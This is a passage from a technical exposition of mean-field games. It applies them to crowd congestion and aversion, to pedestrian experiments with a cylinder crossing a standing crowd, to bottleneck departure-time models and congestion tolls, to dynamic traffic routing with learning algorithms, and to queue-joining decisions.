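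The slope also changes with the crowd. Suppose each unit of time in a long corridor adds ½ to a walker's cost, and there are no random jolts. The speed that minimizes the cost per unit of distance is 1 if the corridor is empty and ½ if m = 1 and a = 2. The slope doubles because each metre of the crowded corridor has a higher cost to cross, so the speed falls by half rather than by the three-quarters shown in the table.

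### Disliking a crowd and being slowed by one

*Aversion* is a penalty for being in a crowd, and *congestion* is a penalty for moving through one. Aversion belongs in the term F(x, m), which applies even when a person stands still, while congestion affects only people who are moving.

Aversion to crowds can make people walk faster, whereas congestion slows them down. Suppose the crowd in the corridor does not slow anyone, but being in it costs an extra 1.5 per unit of time at m = 1. Time there now costs 2 instead of ½, and the best speed is 2 instead of 1. If both effects are present, the best speed is 1, the same as in an empty corridor, so an observer who recorded only walking speeds could conclude that the crowd had no effect.

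### Why a planner's problem no longer fits

With both effects included, the equations are

−∂u/∂t − νΔu + |∇u|²/(2(1 + m)^a) = F(x, m), with u = G(x, m) at time T,

∂m/∂t − νΔm − div(m∇u/(1 + m)^a) = 0, with m given at time 0.

The number ν is the strength of the random jolts. Unlike in the basic model, the density m affects the Hamiltonian as well as F, so the velocity in the second equation depends on m directly as well as through u.

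When a = 0, an equilibrium also solves a planner's problem, as in Guéant's potential games. The planner minimises total effort plus a function of the density whose derivative is F.

With congestion, an additional person at a point makes movement harder for everyone else there. A planner who minimises total effort takes this into account, and the planner's version of the first equation has an extra term,

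½·m·a(1 + m)^(a−1)·|v|².

The players ignore this burden on others, which at m = 1 and a = 2 is as large as the effort of one person walking at the same speed.

Changing the planner's objective does not solve the problem. For the planner to choose the same velocities as the players, the objective must include ½(1 + m)^a·|v|² for each person's movement, so only a function of place, time and density can be adjusted. No such function can cancel the unwanted term, because that term also depends on speed.

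*First-order, stationary mean-field games with congestion* (Gomes, Nurbekyan and Voskanyan, 2017) introduces a new variational formulation, an optimisation problem whose solutions also solve the game's equations, and uses it to prove that a solution exists and is unique. The formulation covers only steady states with no randomness in how people move.

### Where the limit of 2 comes from

Lions's uniqueness condition is the continuous counterpart of Guéant's matrix criterion. Its proof compares two solutions by the same double calculation. Let z be the difference between their densities at some point, and r the difference between their slopes. In one dimension, the movement terms contribute

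[a·p²/(2(1 + m)^(a+1))]·z² − [a·m·p/(1 + m)^(a+1)]·z·r + [m/(1 + m)^a]·r².

If this is never negative and the costs F and G rise with density, the two solutions must coincide. The z² term helps because a crowd that makes movement costly is a worse place to be. The middle term can work against uniqueness because a crowd also slows people who want to leave it. The expression is never negative if

a·m ≤ 2(1 + m).

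The inequality holds at every density only if a is at most 2. If the density never exceeds 4, a can be as large as 2.5. Above the limit, this proof no longer rules out multiple equilibria, though there may still be only one.

Achdou and Porretta work with the more general Hamiltonian |p|^β/(β(m + μ)^α), where β is above 1 and at most 2. The corresponding condition is

α ≤ 4(β − 1)/β,

which gives 2 in the quadratic case, β = 2. If effort instead rises with the cube of speed, then β = 1.5 and the limit on α is 4/3. The effort needed to keep up a given speed is then proportional to (m + μ) to the power α/(β − 1), so that power can be as high as 8/3.

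### Empty floors and extreme crowding

The constant μ matters where the floor is almost empty. With μ = 1, as in the example, walking there still takes effort. With μ = 0, that effort vanishes as the density falls to zero, and the Hamiltonian divides by zero. Very high densities are difficult for a different reason: the Hamiltonian tends to zero, so the first equation gives less control over the slope of u, and mathematicians generally have no upper bound on the density.

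Achdou and Porretta therefore look for *weak solutions*. A classical solution satisfies the equations at every point, so u and m must have enough derivatives. A weak solution only has to satisfy them on average, when they are multiplied by every smooth test function and integrated over space and time. Integration by parts moves the derivatives onto the test function, so u and m can be less smooth.

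The existence proof first caps the density inside the Hamiltonian and smooths the other costs. Schauder's theorem gives a solution of this modified problem. The proof then derives bounds that do not depend on the cap, which makes it possible to remove the cap. For μ > 0, this gives a weak solution over any length of time if α satisfies the condition above. The solution is unique under a strict version of that condition. Earlier results on classical solutions generally needed a short time horizon or stronger limits on the costs.

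The case μ = 0 needs a still weaker definition of a solution. The value u satisfies its equation only as an inequality, because the equation gives incomplete information where nobody is present. To compensate, the definition also requires the population's average value at the start to equal the average cost that people go on to incur. In the quadratic case, existence then requires α to be strictly below 2.

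Smooth solutions are known to exist in a narrower setting. In *Existence for stationary mean field games with quadratic Hamiltonians with congestion*, Gomes and Mitake (2018) study a steady state with μ = 0 and a constant inflow of new people. They prove that a smooth solution exists in any number of dimensions if 0 < α < 1, and that it is unique if the other costs strictly increase with density. The main step is to keep the density m away from zero by bounding 1/m. To do this, they divide each equation by a suitable power of m and subtract one from the other, which cancels the most troublesome terms.

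The proof then starts from a simple game whose known solution has a density of 1 everywhere, and gradually changes it into the game to be solved. One part of this argument works for α up to 2, but the bound on 1/m needs α < 1. *Existence of weak solutions to time-dependent mean-field games* (2020) later obtained weak solutions for a class of time-dependent games that are also singular at zero density.

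### Two crowds, and how to compute them

In *On a mean field game approach modeling congestion and aversion*, Lachapelle and Wolfram (2011) applied these ideas to two groups of pedestrians sharing a space. Each group has its own value function and density, so there are four coupled equations. They treated aversion and congestion as separate classes of problem. They could use an optimisation method for aversion, but solved the differential equations directly for congestion.

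In their simulations of groups walking in opposite directions, people sorted themselves into lanes, as real pedestrians do. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro note that most pedestrian models produce lanes, so this is weak evidence for the game. *Mean-field type modeling of nonlocal crowd aversion in pedestrian crowd dynamics* (Aurell and Djehiche, 2017) extended the model to any finite number of crowds and gave each pedestrian a "personal space", so people respond to the density around them as well as at their exact position.

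The *finite-difference method* is a common way to solve such equations. It divides the floor into cells and time into short steps, and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. For example, the slope of u at a cell is roughly the value in the next cell minus the value in the previous one, divided by twice the cell width. The floor then resembles a graph, with two unknowns per cell at each time step.

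The computer then runs the guessing loop on this grid, using either the new density or an average of the new and old densities as the next guess. In 2010, Yves Achdou and Italo Capuzzo-Dolcetta designed schemes whose two discrete equations match each other in the same way as the continuous ones, so the uniqueness proof also works on the grid.

In simple explicit schemes, the time step must be short enough that nobody crosses more than one cell in it, a requirement known as the *Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition*. With cells 10 cm wide and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a step can last at most 0.067 seconds. One minute in a 10-by-10-metre room then involves 10,000 cells and 900 steps, or 9 million values each of u and m. Random jolts can require even shorter steps. Speeds are unknown in advance, and they can become very high on an almost empty floor if μ = 0. Even when the condition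 is met, simple schemes can blur a sharp edge in the crowd or produce false ripples near it.

### A cylinder crosses a standing crowd

A crowd that parts for an obstacle is a harder test than lanes are. *Mechanical response of dense pedestrian crowds to the crossing of intruders* (Nicolas, Kuperman and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment, run in gymnasiums in Orsay, France, and Bariloche, Argentina. Between 35 and 40 volunteers, mostly students, stood in a marked area at densities of 2 to 6 people per square metre. A staff member inside a cylinder about 70 cm wide walked through the crowd in a nearly straight line. Cameras about 4 metres up recorded the volunteers' hats or headscarves, and software tracked each person's position to within about 10 to 15 cm.

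In Orsay, the researchers asked people to behave as if they were waiting on an underground platform. Those facing the cylinder stepped aside before it reached them and moved back behind it. Almost all movement was sideways. Density rose on both sides of the cylinder, fell behind it, and was average or lower in front. The pattern was similar at all densities, although people moved less in denser crowds. When the cylinder moves through loosely packed grains, it instead pushes them forward and they pile up in front.

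Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players*, compared these data with three models, at a density of 2.5 people per square metre. The first was a simulation of vibrating disks. In the second, each simulated person avoided the most imminent collision, assuming that others would keep their current velocity. The third was a mean-field game with aversion but no congestion, in which a person pays

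½μ|v|² + g·m

per unit of time and cannot enter the cylinder. Here μ is the cost of effort and g is the strength of aversion.

The disks piled up in front of the cylinder. The collision-avoiding people cleared a path, but mostly by walking ahead of it instead of stepping aside. Only the game reproduced both the sideways movement and the low density in front of and behind the cylinder.

Two quantities determine the shape of the game's solution, apart from the cylinder's radius R and speed V. With m₀ the average density and σ the strength of the random jolts, they are

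ξ = σ²·√(μ/(2g·m₀)) and c = √(g·m₀/(2μ)).

The length ξ is the distance over which the density recovers from a disturbance, and c is the typical speed at which people are willing to move. The best match had ξ = 0.15 metres and c = 0.11 metres per second, for a cylinder of radius R = 0.37 metres moving at V = 0.6 metres per second.

A rough calculation with these values shows why stepping aside is worthwhile. Set μ = 1, so that standing at the average density costs 2c², or 0.024 per second. Suppose someone moves 40 cm aside in two seconds, returns in another two, and experiences 50% more crowding throughout. The effort costs 0.08 and the extra crowding about 0.05. Walking ahead of the cylinder at 0.6 metres per second for five seconds would cost 0.9. A person who plans ahead accepts the denser spot because the crowding will soon end, but someone who looks only at the next moment may reject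 it.

The best strategy changes when moving bothers people less. In *Modeling of obstacle avoidance by a dense crowd as a Mean-Field Game*, Butano, Bonnemain and colleagues (2024) raised c from 0.15 to 0.5 while keeping ξ fixed. The simulated people circled around the cylinder and stayed in less crowded areas instead of stepping aside early. How early each person reacts follows from the solution and depends on where they stand, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it in advance.

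### How much the match establishes

Bonnemain and colleagues call the agreement "semi-quantitative". They chose the two parameters to match the data and judged the result by comparing maps of density and velocity. Each experimental map from Orsay is an average over only five to nine crossings. They acknowledge that other collision-avoidance models or parameter values might do better.

The match is better evidence that people anticipate than that they compete. Because the model has no congestion, its equilibrium also solves a planner's problem. Selfish people with aversion g move exactly like fully cooperative people with aversion g/2, who take into account the crowding they cause others. Since g is fitted to the data, the experiment cannot distinguish selfish people from people who cooperate to let the cylinder through. It also provides no estimate of the congestion exponent a.

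*Directional motion of a self-steering active intruder in a dense crowd* gives crowd behaviour a similar role without using game theory. In its simulations, people steer according to what they see, and an intruder's progress depends much more on the crowd clearing a path than on the intruder's own ability to steer around individuals.

Bonnemain and colleagues also applied their game to people boarding a crowded metro, giving passengers a lower final cost if they are on board when the doors close. In the model, those near the doors crowded in while others stayed on the platform, with a gap between the two groups. A photograph of a rush-hour platform in Lyon shows the same gap, but it serves only as an illustration and doesn't measure the effect. The researchers expect mean-field games to struggle where the positions of individual bodies matter, because the games represent the crowd as a smooth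 density, which omits those positions.

### When people cannot see the cylinder

The basic game assumes that everyone knows how the cylinder and the crowd will move. *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information* (Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo, 2023) relaxes this assumption by giving less weight to later costs. A cost s seconds ahead is multiplied by e^(−γs), which adds a term γu to the left side of the HJB equation. People then look roughly 1/γ seconds ahead.

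| Crowd | Fitted γ, per second | Time horizon | Distance covered by a cylinder at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the cylinder | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Facing in random directions | 0.5 | 2 s | 1.2 m |
| Backs to the cylinder | 6 | 0.17 s | 10 cm |

When volunteers faced in random directions, they cleared less space in front of the cylinder. The model reproduced this when only γ was changed, keeping ξ = 0.2 and c = 0.1 from the crowd facing the cylinder. When volunteers had their backs to the cylinder, they piled up in front of it. In the model, this happens when the time horizon is much shorter than ξ/c, which is 2 seconds here.

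The case with backs turned is a less convincing test of the game. It required doubling both ξ and c as well as raising γ. Those trials took place in Bariloche, where the crowd was denser, the cylinder was slightly narrower, and participants were told to make way only on contact. Nicolas and colleagues think the cylinder probably pushed people, but the model has no contact forces, so its simulated people move because they choose to avoid the cylinder at the last moment.

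The comparison also depends on how individual positions are turned into a density map. Nicolas and colleagues assigned each person the area of floor closer to them than to anyone else, which makes the density flat up to the cylinder. Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2024), in *Mean-Field Games Modeling of Anticipation in Dense Crowds*, instead smoothed each person's position with a narrow bell curve, which preserves the drop in density that the game predicts at the cylinder's edge. They call for more experiments on anticipation, partly because it might influence whether stampedes or dangerous waves develop in dense crowds.

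### Do pedestrians really plan like this?

An obvious objection is that nobody solves a pair of differential equations while waiting for a train. Butano and colleagues reply that people learn the behaviour rather than compute it, just as they can judge where a ball will land without knowing the laws of motion. Most people have often made way for someone in a crowd, and that experience may teach them roughly the behaviour they would get by solving the equations. In the 2015 talk on the meeting model, Ullmo had already accepted that a modeller may assume people are rational, but not that they are all trained in applied mathematics.

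This reply limits where the model should apply, because it is plausible for familiar situations such as a busy platform but much less so for a fire or a crush, which few people have experienced and where they may not know what is happening further ahead. Appert-Rolland, who took part in both the experiments and the modelling, acknowledges with Barbaro that full anticipation may be too strong an assumption. Besides discounting, they mention models in which people move towards the equilibrium gradually instead of adopting it at once.

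## Choosing a route and a departure time on congested roads

Drivers cannot step aside as pedestrians do, so they avoid traffic mainly by leaving at a different time or taking a different road. Economists and engineers studied both choices long before mean-field games existed, usually modeling drivers as a continuum. William Vickrey published the standard model of departure times in 1969. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) reviews the work economists have built on it.

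### Vickrey's bottleneck

Suppose 6,000 commuters have to cross a bridge that carries 3,000 cars an hour. They all want to reach the other side at 9:00, unlike the customers in the concert game, who wanted to finish as early as possible. If cars arrive faster than the bridge can carry them, they queue. An hour in the queue costs a driver α = 10, arriving an hour early costs β = 5, and arriving an hour late costs γ = 20. These costs have the same proportions as Small's 1982 estimates, which most simulations use.

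The bridge takes two hours to carry everyone, so the rush lasts two hours. The first and last drivers meet no queue, so their only cost is from being early or late. In equilibrium these two costs are equal. If the first driver crosses x hours before 9:00, then 5x = 20(2 − x), which gives x = 1.6. The rush therefore runs from 7:24 to 9:24, and every driver's cost is 5 × 1.6 = 8. With N drivers and a capacity of s per hour, the cost per driver is βγ/(β + γ) × N/s.

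The wait must vary so that all the times in between are equally attractive. Let Q be the wait of someone who joins the queue at time t. For a driver who will arrive early, the cost is 10Q + 5(9:00 − t − Q), with times in hours. This stays constant only if Q grows by one minute for each minute that passes, so cars must join at 6,000 an hour, twice the bridge's capacity. Someone who joins at 8:12 waits 48 minutes and crosses exactly on time. For drivers who join later and arrive late, Q must shrink by 40 seconds each minute, so only 1,000 cars an hour join.

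| Joins the queue | Crosses | Cost of queueing | Cost of being early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 7:24 | 0 | 8 |
| 7:48 | 8:12 | 4 | 4 |
| 8:12 | 9:00 | 8 | 0 |
| 8:48 | 9:12 | 4 | 4 |
| 9:24 | 9:24 | 0 | 8 |

The total cost is 48,000, and exactly half of it comes from queueing. Small points out that measuring congestion by travel times alone therefore misses the other half. As in the concert game, neither half depends on how much drivers dislike queueing, but the model needs α to be larger than β. Otherwise drivers would rather sit in the queue than arrive early, and no gradual build-up of traffic could make them indifferent between departure times.

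### Tolls and the planner's solution

Mathematicians call the planner's version of a mean-field game *mean-field control*. Let J(π, μ) be a driver's expected cost from strategy π when the traffic is μ. In equilibrium, each driver minimises J(π, μ) and takes μ as given. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one strategy, possibly randomised, for everybody and minimises J(π, μ(π)), where μ(π) is the traffic that results when everyone uses π. The planner therefore accounts for each driver's effect on the others, which the drivers ignore.

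As in the concert game, the planner at the bridge keeps the same crossing times but removes the queue, by having cars arrive at 3,000 an hour. This halves the total cost to 24,000. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) likewise gives a price of anarchy of 2 for Vickrey's model. The planner's schedule is not an equilibrium without a toll, because with no queue everyone would want to cross closer to 9:00.

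A toll that changes over time can remove the queue. At each crossing time, the toll equals the queueing cost that a driver crossing then would have borne without it. It starts at 0 at 7:24, rises by 5 an hour to reach 8 at 9:00, and falls by 20 an hour to reach 0 again at 9:24. Each driver's total cost is still 8, but half of the combined cost is now toll revenue, and the operator can return this 24,000 to drivers. Small adds that a casual observer who saw the empty approach road might conclude that the toll was no longer necessary.

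This toll equals the cost that each driver imposes on others, so drivers who pay it face the same trade-off as the planner. Someone who takes a place on the bridge at 8:00 pushes each of the 1,800 drivers who cross before then one place earlier, which is 1.2 seconds. This costs them 1,800 × 5/3,000 = 3 in total, which is the toll at 8:00. Someone who crosses at 9:12 pushes 600 drivers one place later, at a total cost of 600 × 20/3,000 = 4, which is the toll at 9:12.

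The same principle applies to roads where the travel time ℓ(x) rises with the traffic x. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the *Pigouvian toll* as x·ℓ′(x), the delay that one more driver causes the others, calculated at the planner's traffic level. On Pigou's narrow road, the toll is equivalent to half an hour of travel time.

Tolls can also discourage trips that are worth less than the congestion they cause. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), people value a trip at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each traveller's cost equals the share of people who travel. Without a toll, the half with the highest valuations travel, because the person in the middle values the trip at ½ and it costs ½. Total welfare is highest when only the top third travel. A toll of ⅓ achieves this and raises welfare from ⅛ to ⅙.

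If everyone had to drive, a constant all-day toll at the bridge would not shorten the queue, because it would add the same amount to the cost of every departure time. It helps only by keeping some people off the road. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) finds that constant tolls can still do fairly well. In its analysis of data from the San Francisco Bay Area and New York City, the constant toll that maximised revenue raised roughly 80–90% as much as the best time-varying toll. Total costs were at most 8–20% above the lowest achievable level.

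When drivers differ, time-varying tolls can also improve the order in which they travel. Small explains that, without a toll, people with a low ratio of β to α travel furthest from the preferred time, whereas a planner would assign those times to people with a low β. Suppose one group has α = 20 and β = 6, and another has α = 8 and β = 4. Among those who arrive early, the first group arrives first because it particularly dislikes queueing, even though being early costs it more than it costs the second group. The right toll removes the queue and reverses this order.

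Setting such tolls requires information that a planner may not have. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) proposes a scheme for drivers whose preferences differ and whom the planner observes only in aggregate. William Sandholm's earlier method charged everyone the cost they currently imposed on others, which turned the problem into a potential game with total welfare as its potential, but it does not work in this setting. The new tolls can be inaccurate while drivers are still learning, but they approach the correct values as behaviour settles. The paper proves that the social optimum is globally stable if drivers follow *replicator dynamics*, a rule under which strategies that do better than average gain users.

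### Departure times across a whole city

Vickrey's model puts all the congestion at a single point. *On the Nash equilibrium for a model of traffic flow* (2026) instead lets trip duration depend on traffic flow along a road. It fixes a cost c and finds, for each moment, the largest number of drivers who could have left by then without any driver's cost exceeding c. Under further conditions, every driver's cost is exactly c. In the bridge example, a limit of 4 would accommodate 3,000 drivers, and a limit of 8 accommodates all 6,000.

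*Departure Time Choice Models in Urban Transportation Systems* (Ameli, Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues, 2021) applies mean-field games to a whole city. It uses a *bathtub model*, which treats the road network as one pool of traffic in which everyone moves at the same speed, and that speed falls as the share of the population on the road rises. Each traveller has a trip length and a desired arrival time, and has the same three kinds of cost as Vickrey's commuters. The mean field is the distribution of departure times and trip lengths, from which a traveller can work out the speed at every moment.

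At the best departure time, a driver gains nothing by leaving slightly earlier or later. Someone who leaves a minute later misses a minute of driving at the current speed and has to make up the distance at the end of the trip. If traffic moves at 40 km/h at departure and 20 km/h on arrival, this takes two minutes, so the person arrives two minutes later and spends one more minute on the road. With α = 10 and β = 5, the extra minute of travel cancels the benefit of being two minutes less early. People who arrive early therefore leave when the speed is α/(α − β) times the speed on arrival, or twice that speed in this example. For those who arrive late, the ratio is α/(α + γ), or one third with γ = 20. For those who arrive on time, it lies between these values.

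Ameli and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium exists for any tolerance ε above zero if trip lengths are smoothly distributed and traffic never comes to a halt. Their bound on how many people can leave at about the same time grows without limit as ε shrinks. They suggest that an exact equilibrium might have groups of people leaving at the same instant.

They tested their algorithm on a problem that Raphaël Lamotte and Nikolas Geroliminis had solved in 2018. The algorithm needed 259 rounds instead of 2,000 and reached an average cost of 12.01 instead of 12.66. Each round took about 3.5 times as long, but total computing time still fell by 54%.

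The larger application covers 25 km² in the north of Lyon from 6:30 to 10:40 a.m. The data contain 62,450 trips, but 51,215 begin or end outside the area and keep their original departure times. The algorithm chose departure times for the other 11,235 and settled after 56 rounds. The resulting departure times put fewer cars on the road at once than the original ones.

The Lyon study is evidence that the method can handle a problem of this size, but it does not show that drivers behave as the model predicts. Nobody had asked the drivers when they wanted to arrive, so Ameli and colleagues inferred desired arrival times from actual ones. For example, they assigned a desired time of 8:00 to everyone who arrived between 7:45 and 8:15. The lower traffic in the computed equilibrium could mean that real drivers coordinate badly, or that the inferred times and assumed costs are wrong.

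### Choosing a route while traffic changes

In a dynamic routing game, drivers choose where to go at each junction, and the traffic they meet depends on when they get there. In an early mean-field version, *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games* (2019), every driver moves from one intersection to the next in one time step. In *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) object that models of this type include congestion only as a cost. A driver's cost can then differ from the time the trip takes, which makes the models hard for traffic engineers to use.

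In their own game, congestion changes the trip itself. A driver's state has three parts: the current link (a stretch of road), the time left before reaching its end, and the destination. The action is the choice of the next link. On entering link ℓ, the driver receives a travel time c_ℓ(x), where x is the share of all drivers on that link at that moment. A typical formula is

c_ℓ(x) = t₀(1 + a(x/k)^b),

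where t₀ is the time on an empty road, k is the link's capacity as a share of the population, and a and b are positive constants. The driver's total cost is the arrival time. Drivers affect each other only through the traffic on each link, which is the mean field. Their departure times are part of the data and not a choice.

Cabannes and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if costs vary continuously with behaviour. They also show that one may not exist if costs jump. Suppose that each of two roads takes 1 hour when lightly used and 2 hours when heavily used. The first road slows down when its share of drivers reaches one half, and the second only when its share exceeds one half. However drivers split between them, one road is fast and the other slow, so some drivers always want to switch and no equilibrium exists. The same problem can arise when a computer rounds travel times to whole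 time steps, because rounding makes them jump.

Their version of the *Braess network* shows how the game works. Drivers go from A to D through B, C, or both. The links AB and CD each take 1 + x, where x is the fraction of drivers using that link, while AC and BD always take 2. A shortcut from B to C takes 0.25. In equilibrium, a quarter of drivers go through B only, a quarter go through C only, and half use the shortcut. AB and CD then each carry three-quarters of the drivers and take 1.75, so all three routes take 3.75.

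If the shortcut closed, drivers would divide evenly between the two remaining routes, and everyone's trip would take only 3.5. This is *Braess's paradox*, in which adding a road slows everyone down. Small describes a related effect with two bottlenecks in a row, where restricting the flow through the first can reduce total costs.

### How much could one driver gain?

A mean-field strategy is useful in a finite game only if individual drivers have little reason to abandon it. Cabannes and colleagues measure this with the *average deviation incentive*, the time a driver could expect to save by switching to the best alternative while everyone else keeps to the strategy.

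In their version of Pigou's network, one road takes 2 and the other takes 1 + 2x, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, so a continuum of drivers splits evenly between them. Suppose instead that N drivers each toss a fair coin. A driver who takes the second road adds to its traffic, so that driver's expected travel time is 2 + 1/N. A driver who always took the first road instead of tossing the coin would save 1/(2N) on average. With 20 drivers, that is 0.025 on a trip of about 2.

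For a similar pair of roads, the value given by the paper's own formula shrinks only as fast as 1/√N. The formula uses the better road for each possible split of the other drivers, as if a driver could see the split before choosing. This overstates the incentive, since all drivers choose at the same time.

| Network | Drivers | Incentive to deviate | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou, 2 roads | above about 20 | close to zero | about 2 |
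| Braess, 5 links | above about 30 | about 0.05 or less | 3.75 |
| Sioux Falls, 76 links | continuum representing 14,000 | 1.55 | about 27.5 |

Cabannes and colleagues used Sioux Falls, a standard test network for traffic models, and sent 7,000 vehicles in each direction between two nodes, all at time 0. After 100 rounds of computation, a driver could still save 1.55, or nearly 6% of the trip, and some vehicles arrived later than others that had left the same place at the same time.

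Unlike the figures for the two small networks, the Sioux Falls figure measures how far the computation was from an equilibrium of the continuum model. The game with 14,000 separate players was too large for the incentive to be calculated, so the experiment does not show how well the continuum model approximates that game.

The main advantage of treating drivers as a continuum is faster computation. In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) timed 20 rounds of two algorithms on a Braess network with 50 drivers. A standard algorithm for finite games took about 120 seconds, while a mean-field algorithm took 0.076 seconds. The two results may not be equally accurate after the same number of rounds.

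The traffic model has two limitations. A driver's time on a link is fixed on entry, so someone who enters just after a large group has left the link can overtake someone who entered just before it left. Queues do not spill back from one link onto another. Cabannes and colleagues list both as problems for future work and note that solving them may require drivers to respond to traffic across the whole network.

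### Choosing a speed as well as a route

*Dynamic driving and routing games for autonomous vehicles on networks* (2020) models drivers who choose their speed along each road (an edge of the network) and their next road at each junction (a node). These decisions form two linked mean-field games, and later researchers call the combination a *dual mean-field game*.

On each road e, a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives the lowest remaining cost u_e(x, t) for a driver at position x, and a Kolmogorov equation moves the density of cars at the chosen speeds. At junction j, a driver takes the road with the lowest remaining cost:

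V_j(t) = min u_e(0, t), over all roads e that leave j.

The value V_j is the remaining cost at the end of every road that leads into j, so conditions farther ahead affect how fast drivers go now. For instance, a driver who expects the next road to clear soon may gain by slowing down. These drivers choose their next road at each junction, whereas people in the branching corridors of the meeting problem entered a corridor at random.

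The dual game's additional detail makes its equations harder to solve. The routing game of Cabannes and colleagues needs only a travel time for each link, but the dual game has to follow the density and the remaining cost at every point along each link. The benefit is that travel times result from the speeds drivers choose instead of a fixed formula. Later work on dual games uses reinforcement learning to find equilibria on large networks without setting an end time in advance.

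### Finding an equilibrium by repeated play

Most routing games are too complicated to solve with formulas, so researchers simulate drivers who play repeatedly and adjust their choices. The researchers track progress with the average deviation incentive, known as *exploitability* in the literature on learning, which is zero at an equilibrium.

In the opening section's example of two identical roads, the travel time on each road, in hours, equals the share of drivers on that road. Under plain best response, all drivers switch roads at every iteration, so exploitability stays at one hour.

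In fictitious play, drivers respond to the average of all past rounds, and only that average settles at an equal split. Its exploitability is 3.7 minutes after 9 rounds and 18 seconds after 99.

A related method, *damping*, always gives the newest round the same weight. With a weight of 10%, the estimated share ends up alternating between 47.4% and 52.6%. Fictitious play avoids this because it gives each new round less weight than the last, and that weight shrinks to zero.

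Another remedy is to make the response less abrupt. Under a *softmax* rule, drivers choose better roads more often but not always, and a temperature τ controls how random their choices are. Guo and Laurière analyse this rule for two options. On the two identical roads with τ = 0.1, softmax with damping is certain to converge if each new round has a weight below one third. But if people preferred the busier option strongly enough, no amount of damping would make the even split stable, because damping prevents overshooting but doesn't stop a crowd from attracting more people.

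*Online mirror descent* is the method behind the Sioux Falls result. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the traffic that the current strategy produces.
2. For each link a driver could take next, calculate the expected payoff of taking it and then following the current strategy.
3. Add these payoffs to a running score for each choice, and apply the softmax rule to the scores.

Unlike fictitious play, the method never has to compute a best response. If 90% of drivers start on the first of the two identical roads and the step size (the weight of each new payoff divided by the temperature) is 1, the share on that road goes from 90% to 80%, 69%, 60%, 55% and 53%, and continues towards one half. Both the strategy and its average converge here. With a step size above 4, the method overshoots and the equal split becomes unstable.

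Guo and Laurière found the same sensitivity in simulations of a crowd moving through a concert venue. With mild congestion, a step size of 0.1 gave the lowest exploitability of all the methods they tested. When congestion was ten times as strong, that step size failed, and 0.01 did much better.

### What the methods guarantee

Plain best response converges if the loop is a contraction, which usually requires a short game or weak interactions between players. In potential games, fictitious play works like a standard optimisation method that steps towards the minimum of one function. Fictitious play and online mirror descent both converge under the monotonicity condition and some further assumptions. Many of the proofs are for learning in continuous time, and versions with separate rounds need additional conditions on the step size.

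The guarantees for monotone games also allow the population to affect a player's rewards but assume it does not affect how the player moves between states. In the routing game of Cabannes and colleagues, traffic determines travel times, so these guarantees do not apply. The evidence that mirror descent works on such networks comes from measuring exploitability after running it.

Guo and Laurière present a method that needs neither monotonicity nor a potential. It rewrites the equilibrium conditions as a function that is zero only at an equilibrium, and reduces it by gradient descent. Its guarantee holds only if the search starts close enough to an equilibrium. The guarantee also requires travel between states to depend smoothly on the mean field, a condition that fails when travel times are rounded.

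Departure times are harder still, because the monotonicity condition fails in Vickrey's model. For any two departure patterns that start at the same moment and keep the bridge busy, the integral in the condition is zero or negative. This is because a longer queue is worse for a late driver than for an early one, who at least arrives closer to the desired time. Carlos Daganzo proved in 1985 that the equilibrium is nevertheless unique, but drivers may not find it by trial and error. Ameli and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Takamasa Iryo that replicator dynamics do not lead to a stable equilibrium even if all drivers are alike. Their own algorithm, which they describe as a heuristic, lets a shrinking share of travellers revise their plans in each round, starting with those who have the highest costs.

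Reinforcement learning is useful when exact calculation is impossible. Simulated drivers try different roads, observe how long the rest of the trip takes, and update their estimates of each choice. Sampling introduces errors, and storing the estimates in a neural network adds more, so convergence proofs for exact calculations do not automatically apply. In their mirror-descent experiments on the Braess network, Guo and Laurière avoided sampling by calculating every expected value directly.

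A large population also gives a learning algorithm a lot of information to process. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) studies how to learn a shorter summary of the population. Its test network has 25 pairs of origins and destinations with 16 possible routes each, so fully describing everyone's route choices takes 400 numbers. But travel costs depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 links, so 56 numbers are enough.

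## Deciding whether to join a queue, and which one

In many settings, customers arrive at random times and choose whether to join a queue or, if there are several, which one to join, whereas commuters and concert-goers all make the trip and choose when to arrive. Queue-joining games have no end date, so researchers usually look for a *stationary equilibrium*, in which the customers' strategy is the best response to the long-run pattern of queues it produces.

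Such a game can have many customers in two ways. One is a steady stream through a single queue. Thousands of people may pass through in a year, and none of them noticeably affects the average wait, but the queue's length never becomes predictable. If a server can handle 10 customers an hour and 6 an hour join at random times, the server is idle 40% of the time, and five or more people are present 8% of the time, however long the stream continues.

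The other way is to have many queues side by side. The randomness of individual queues then averages out, and in the limit the share of queues of each length is deterministic. This is a mean-field limit in the strict sense. Customers of a single queue also respond to a statistic that no individual affects, but that statistic is an average over time, and the queue each customer finds is still random.

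### One queue that customers cannot see

Suppose 12 potential customers an hour come to a single server who can handle 10 an hour. Being served is worth 5 to each customer, and each hour in the system, including the service itself, costs them 20. Customers cannot see the queue before deciding whether to join, and they cannot leave once they have joined. Edelson and Hildebrand studied this kind of queue in 1975.

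With random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, a customer spends an average of 1/(10 − x) hours in the system if x customers an hour join. If nobody else joined, a customer would spend 6 minutes there, at a cost of 2, and gain 3. If everyone joined, the queue would grow without limit. In equilibrium, customers are indifferent, so

20/(10 − x) = 5, which gives x = 6.

Half of the potential customers join. They spend an average of 15 minutes in the system, and the cost of that time equals the value of being served, so their net benefit is zero. If 24 potential customers came each hour instead of 12, a quarter would join and the queue would be the same. Joining becomes less attractive as more people join, which satisfies the monotonicity condition and makes the equilibrium unique.

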